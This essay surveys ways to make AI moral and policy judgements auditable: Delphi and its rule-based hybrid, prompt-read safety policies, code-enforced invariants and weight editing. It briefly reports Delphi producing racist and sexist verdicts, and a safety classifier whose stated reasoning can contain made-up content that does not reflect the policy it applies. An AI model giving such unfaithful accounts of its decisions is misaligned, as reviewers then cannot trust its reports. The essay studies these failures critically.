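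*HOLogicBench* (2026) keeps the rules fixed in 250 law and finance cases and changes one fact that either should or shouldn't reverse the decision. The irrelevant change serves as a control, because a model that reverses its decision after both kinds of change is unstable rather than applying the rules. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) sets thresholds for tests of this kind. It counts a claim that an edit matters as true if the edit changes how often a behavior occurs by at least 50 points, and as false if the change is 15 points or less. By that standard, negating James's rule clearly matters, while the effect of deleting it falls between the two thresholds.

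### Delphi and its ten principles

Delphi shows how training a norm collection into a model's weights affects auditability, and how much of that auditability explicit rules can restore. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained this 11-billion-parameter model on 1.7 million judgments, about 1.5 million of them based on Social Chemistry 101. Delphi gives short verdicts, such as "it's rude", on everyday situations. It matched crowdworkers' labels on 92.8% of new items from the same collection, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. Training on only 0.1% of the examples gave 86.9%, so the rest added 5.9 percentage points.

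Delphi's failures became obvious once the public could use it. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* recounts that Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay but spending $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors easily got it to produce racist and sexist verdicts. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that it struggled to assess unlawful acts, such as running a red light when in a hurry. Jiang and colleagues report that it labeled eating with the left hand normal in India and Sri Lanka, where people consider it unclean.

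They also combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi gave the wrong answer for 1.3% of the statements and about 6% of those about economic groups, such as poor or homeless people. When the statements described what people should have, the error rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the errors may therefore have occurred because Delphi treated the statements as descriptions of the world rather than as principles.

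The researchers could not fix these errors by finding and editing the responsible entries, so they had annotators correct Delphi's answers to 78,131 queries from the public website and trained a new version with the results. This lowered the error rate on the rights statements from 1.3% to 0.7%.

Their hybrid version keeps Delphi but adds rules based on ten moral principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". It judges a situation in four steps:

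1. **Divide and rephrase.** A program splits the situation into parts, and GPT-3 paraphrases it. "Killing a bear to save your child" contains "killing a bear" and "save your child".
2. **Ask Delphi.** Delphi judges the original wording, the paraphrases and the parts.
3. **Apply the rules.** COMET, the model trained to complete ATOMIC's triples, infers likely causes and effects. A program searches these for morally important terms and applies the matching rules.
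4. **Resolve conflicts.** The program finds judgments that contradict one another, decides which to keep, and takes a majority vote among them.

In the last step, the program maximizes

Σ w<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub> + Σ x<sub>ij</sub>, with x<sub>ij</sub> ≤ 2 − x<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>j</sub>

Here x<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the program keeps judgment i and 0 if it drops it. For each conflicting pair, x<sub>ij</sub> adds a point unless the program keeps both judgments. The weight w<sub>i</sub> is 3 for Delphi's verdicts on the original wording and paraphrases, and 1 for its verdicts on parts and for the rules.

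Suppose Delphi labels "genocide if it creates jobs" acceptable as worded, but labels two paraphrases and the part "genocide" wrong, and the action also violates the rule against killing. Keeping all five judgments scores 3 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 11. Dropping the positive judgment loses 3 points but gains 1 for each of the four conflicts it resolves, for a score of 8 + 4 = 12, so the program drops it and returns a negative verdict.

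In this part of the system, anyone can test exactly whether a rule is used faithfully by removing it and repeating the calculation. Without the rule against killing, keeping and dropping the approval both score 10, and the vote is negative either way. So the rule appears in the graph but didn't decide this verdict. It also isn't a hard limit, since it has a third of the weight of Delphi's own verdict on the situation.

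The hybrid raised accuracy by 3.7% on difficult queries from the public website and lowered it by 2.0% on a sample of the original collection. The gain is modest, especially since the researchers chose the difficult queries partly because Delphi did badly on them. The better argument for the hybrid is that a reviewer can see which judgments conflicted and change a rule. But Delphi's individual verdicts are still as opaque, and the rule against killing applies only if COMET and the keyword search detect a killing.

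### Policies that a model reads when it decides

A developer can also put the rules in the prompt and have a model apply them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two openly available models that do this. Each takes a written policy and a piece of content, and returns a classification with its reasoning. For example, a gaming forum could use one to find posts about cheating, and would only have to edit the written policy to change what the model looks for. Older classifiers have to be retrained when the policy changes, because they learn from thousands of labeled examples and never receive the policy.

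Written rules are easy to read and correct, but a model can still misapply them. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model was 46.3% accurate when classifying content under several policies at once, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning. The test is strict, because one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better, so a developer may have to give up some accuracy to get rules that are easy to change.

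The model's reasoning is not a dependable audit trail either. OpenAI warns that it can contain made-up content, including statements that don't reflect the policy. Some newer systems make such errors easier to spot. *LPG* (2026) describes a model that must cite violated rules by number, and *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes one whose reasoning names the violated categories. A reviewer can check that a cited rule exists, but the model may still have picked the wrong one.

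*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models name exactly the right set of violated rules across 1,000 conversations, each paired with three policies of increasing difficulty. The simplest policies averaged 16 independent rules. The next averaged 29 and included exceptions and extra conditions. The hardest averaged 33 and used invented concepts, so that models couldn't rely on what they had already learned.

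| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

As with the Medium questions in *CultureForest*, one error makes the whole answer wrong. If errors were independent, GPT-5.5's 54.0% would mean that it judged about 96% of individual rules correctly. That accuracy may be good enough for deciding whether to block a post, but not for telling its author which rule they broke, because an author who is given the wrong rule will prepare a defense that doesn't address the actual violation.

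gpt-oss-safeguard handled exceptions and conditions much better when it checked one rule at a time, partly because Zhang and colleagues had already grouped each rule with the others that affected it. An organization could do the same by storing exceptions next to the rules they modify. Some errors would remain, because the models also matched keywords without checking who had said something or whether they had denied it. For example, an assistant could apply the ban on hot food to a message in which James says he won't be eating at his desk.

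The operator of such a system can guarantee which text was in the prompt, but whether that text applies to the case and whether it affected the answer still depend on the model.

### Rules enforced in code

Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, removes the language model from the final check. An expert first writes an ontology, a formal description of the things in a field and how they relate. A language model converts it into code that defines several agents and a set of invariants, which are conditions that must always hold. The agents can only propose actions. A central program checks each proposal against the invariants, carries it out or rejects it, and records the decision and its reason in a log that no agent can alter.

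One system checks whether a public health program in Arizona will pay for drug tests. A patient who has gone more than 90 days without a positive test can have three detailed tests in 90 days, while a patient in the first 30 days can have only one every seven days. Suppose a patient in the first group has a negative detailed test on March 23. On March 26 a quick test detects opioids, and the clinic orders another detailed test. The positive result has moved the patient into the stricter group, so the health program won't pay for the new test. A billing agent with old information would count it as the second of three permitted tests, but the system's central program has the billing, laboratory and clinical records, so it can apply the right limit.

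The other system has nine invariants for reporting security flaws in software. One generally prevents publication of a flaw until a fix is available or an agreed deadline has passed. Sterling proves that the central program never carries out an action that breaks an invariant, whatever the agents propose, and that the log contains every decision. When the program refuses a proposal, it logs the check that the proposal failed, so the logged reason is, by design, the actual reason for the refusal.

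The proof doesn't show that the invariants are sensible or that the facts from outside are correct. If someone enters the wrong test result, the program will apply the right rule and reach the wrong conclusion. A human supervisor can also approve an action that breaks an invariant, although the log will record it.

James's employer could enforce its ban this way if each order had a field for "hot" and a field for "at desk". Someone, or some model, would still have to decide whether lukewarm soup is hot. The norm "It's rude to eat strong-smelling food in a shared office" is much harder to turn into code, because people would have to agree on how strong is too strong. Most entries in Social Chemistry 101 resemble the norm about smells, so few of them can have this kind of guarantee.

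### Editing an entry or editing the weights

A developer can also change what a model has learned by editing its weights directly. One method, ROME, treats part of the model as a matrix W that converts a list of numbers for a subject, k, into a list for what the model has learned about it. To replace that with v, it adds

ΔW = (v − Wk)k<sup>T</sup> / (k<sup>T</sup>k)

The new matrix gives exactly v for k. For another subject, represented by k′, the output shifts by (v − Wk)(k<sup>T</sup>k′) / (k<sup>T</sup>k), which is zero only if the dot product of k and k′ is zero. An edit about butter knives may therefore also affect what the model produces about chef's knives.

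*CaseEdit* (Reddy and Kuo, 2025) tested several editing methods on unusual uses, properties and locations of household objects, based on ATOMIC 2020. One edit taught a model with 3 billion weights that its user tightens screws with a butter knife. After 50 edits in a row, the best method, AlphaEdit, scored 0.93 out of 1 on direct questions about the edits and 0.90 on questions that required applying them. It scored 0.87 on whether related knowledge had survived, but this score is hard to interpret because the unedited model, which had no editing damage, scored 0.

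The edits also weakened as they accumulated. The table shows the average probability that the model gave the new answer, out of five options.

| Method | Before editing | After 1 edit | After 10 edits | After 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| MEMIT | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| ROME | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| MEND | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

After 100 edits, three of the four methods were barely above 0.20, the value an even spread over the five options would give. Adding 100 lines to a knowledge base doesn't weaken the first line, though it can make that line harder to find in a search.

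Training a rule into the weights can fail too. *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?* (2026) reports a pilot in which a model had to learn from examples that an invented word, "zentrium", overrides a color command. None of the 12 training runs met the target of 90% accuracy on the basic task, the new rules and unrelated prompts. With new wordings, the model that had learned the rule answered only 25.3% of unrelated prompts correctly. The original model answered 61.8% of ordinary prompts correctly with those wordings, so the new rule wasn't the only cause of errors.

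An entry is easier to audit because people can read the correction, see who made it and undo it. Reddy and Kuo didn't compare editing with retrieval, and their edits weren't about norms, so their results don't show which method changes behavior more reliably. In a collection as large as Social Chemistry 101, several other entries may contain much the same rule as the old version of a corrected entry, and the search may return one of those instead. The model may also follow its weights when they conflict with the new text. A developer who corrects an entry should therefore repeat the swap test with the old and new versions.

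### A short policy instead of a large collection

If the benefit is that people can read and change the rules, a two-page policy or a "constitution" of general principles seems better than a graph of 100,000 entries. Reading that many entries at ten seconds each would take about 278 hours, or seven working weeks. Employees can read two pages in one sitting, and the whole text fits in a prompt, so there is no need for a search that might miss the relevant rule. This is a convincing objection to using large graphs for reading and correcting norms.

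If the system shows James the one entry behind the refusal he received, he can trace the decision without reading the whole collection, provided the entry really affected it. Seeing that entry doesn't help him find out in advance what the assistant will refuse, or notice that two other entries contradict it.

A stronger reply is that short policies leave more to the model. "Be considerate of colleagues" is easy to inspect, but the verdict on curry comes from the model's weights, which James can't inspect. More detail does seem to help. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches the web and drafts a full moderation policy from a brief description. Models classified content better with these policies than with definitions alone. However, the policies were organized documents, not collections of 100,000 separate judgments, and *SafePyramid*'s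 results suggest that even 30 interacting rules can be too many for a model to apply reliably.

Large collections are easier to justify when there are many norms to cover, such as etiquette in 75 countries, which no two-page policy could include in full. Even then, a developer could keep a short policy that sets priorities and retrieve a few local entries for each request. Editing a policy won't change a model that has already learned the old version during training, though people can still read the policy if the company publishes it. OpenAI says its main reasoning models learn its safety policies this way.

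### Objections and reviewers

To contest a decision, James needs to know what he is disputing. He might challenge the facts by saying that his curry was a cold salad, the rule's scope by saying that it doesn't apply on weekends, or the rule itself by saying that it is unfair. Only the last objection requires a new rule, though the second may call for a clearer one. His neighbor should be able to object too, since she has to put up with the smell if the assistant allows the order.

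A written entry makes these objections possible, but someone still has to hear them. James can take his to whoever is responsible for office rules. NormBank's builders released it once, alongside a paper, so a person who disagrees with an entry may have nobody to ask. Delphi's visitors influenced its next version because their queries became training data, but paid annotators decided the correct answers, and the people Delphi had insulted had no special say.

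The experiments described above test models, so they don't show whether displaying norms helps reviewers catch mistakes. Seeing the cited rule could help a reviewer notice that it doesn't fit the case, or it could make a bad decision look official. A fair test would give three groups of reviewers the same 100 decisions, 20 of them wrong. One group would see only the decisions, another would also see the norm that influenced each decision, and the third would see a plausible norm that had no influence. Researchers would count the mistakes each group caught and the correct decisions it rejected. If the third group approved more of the wrong decisions than the first, showing a norm that didn't influence the decision would be worse than showing none.
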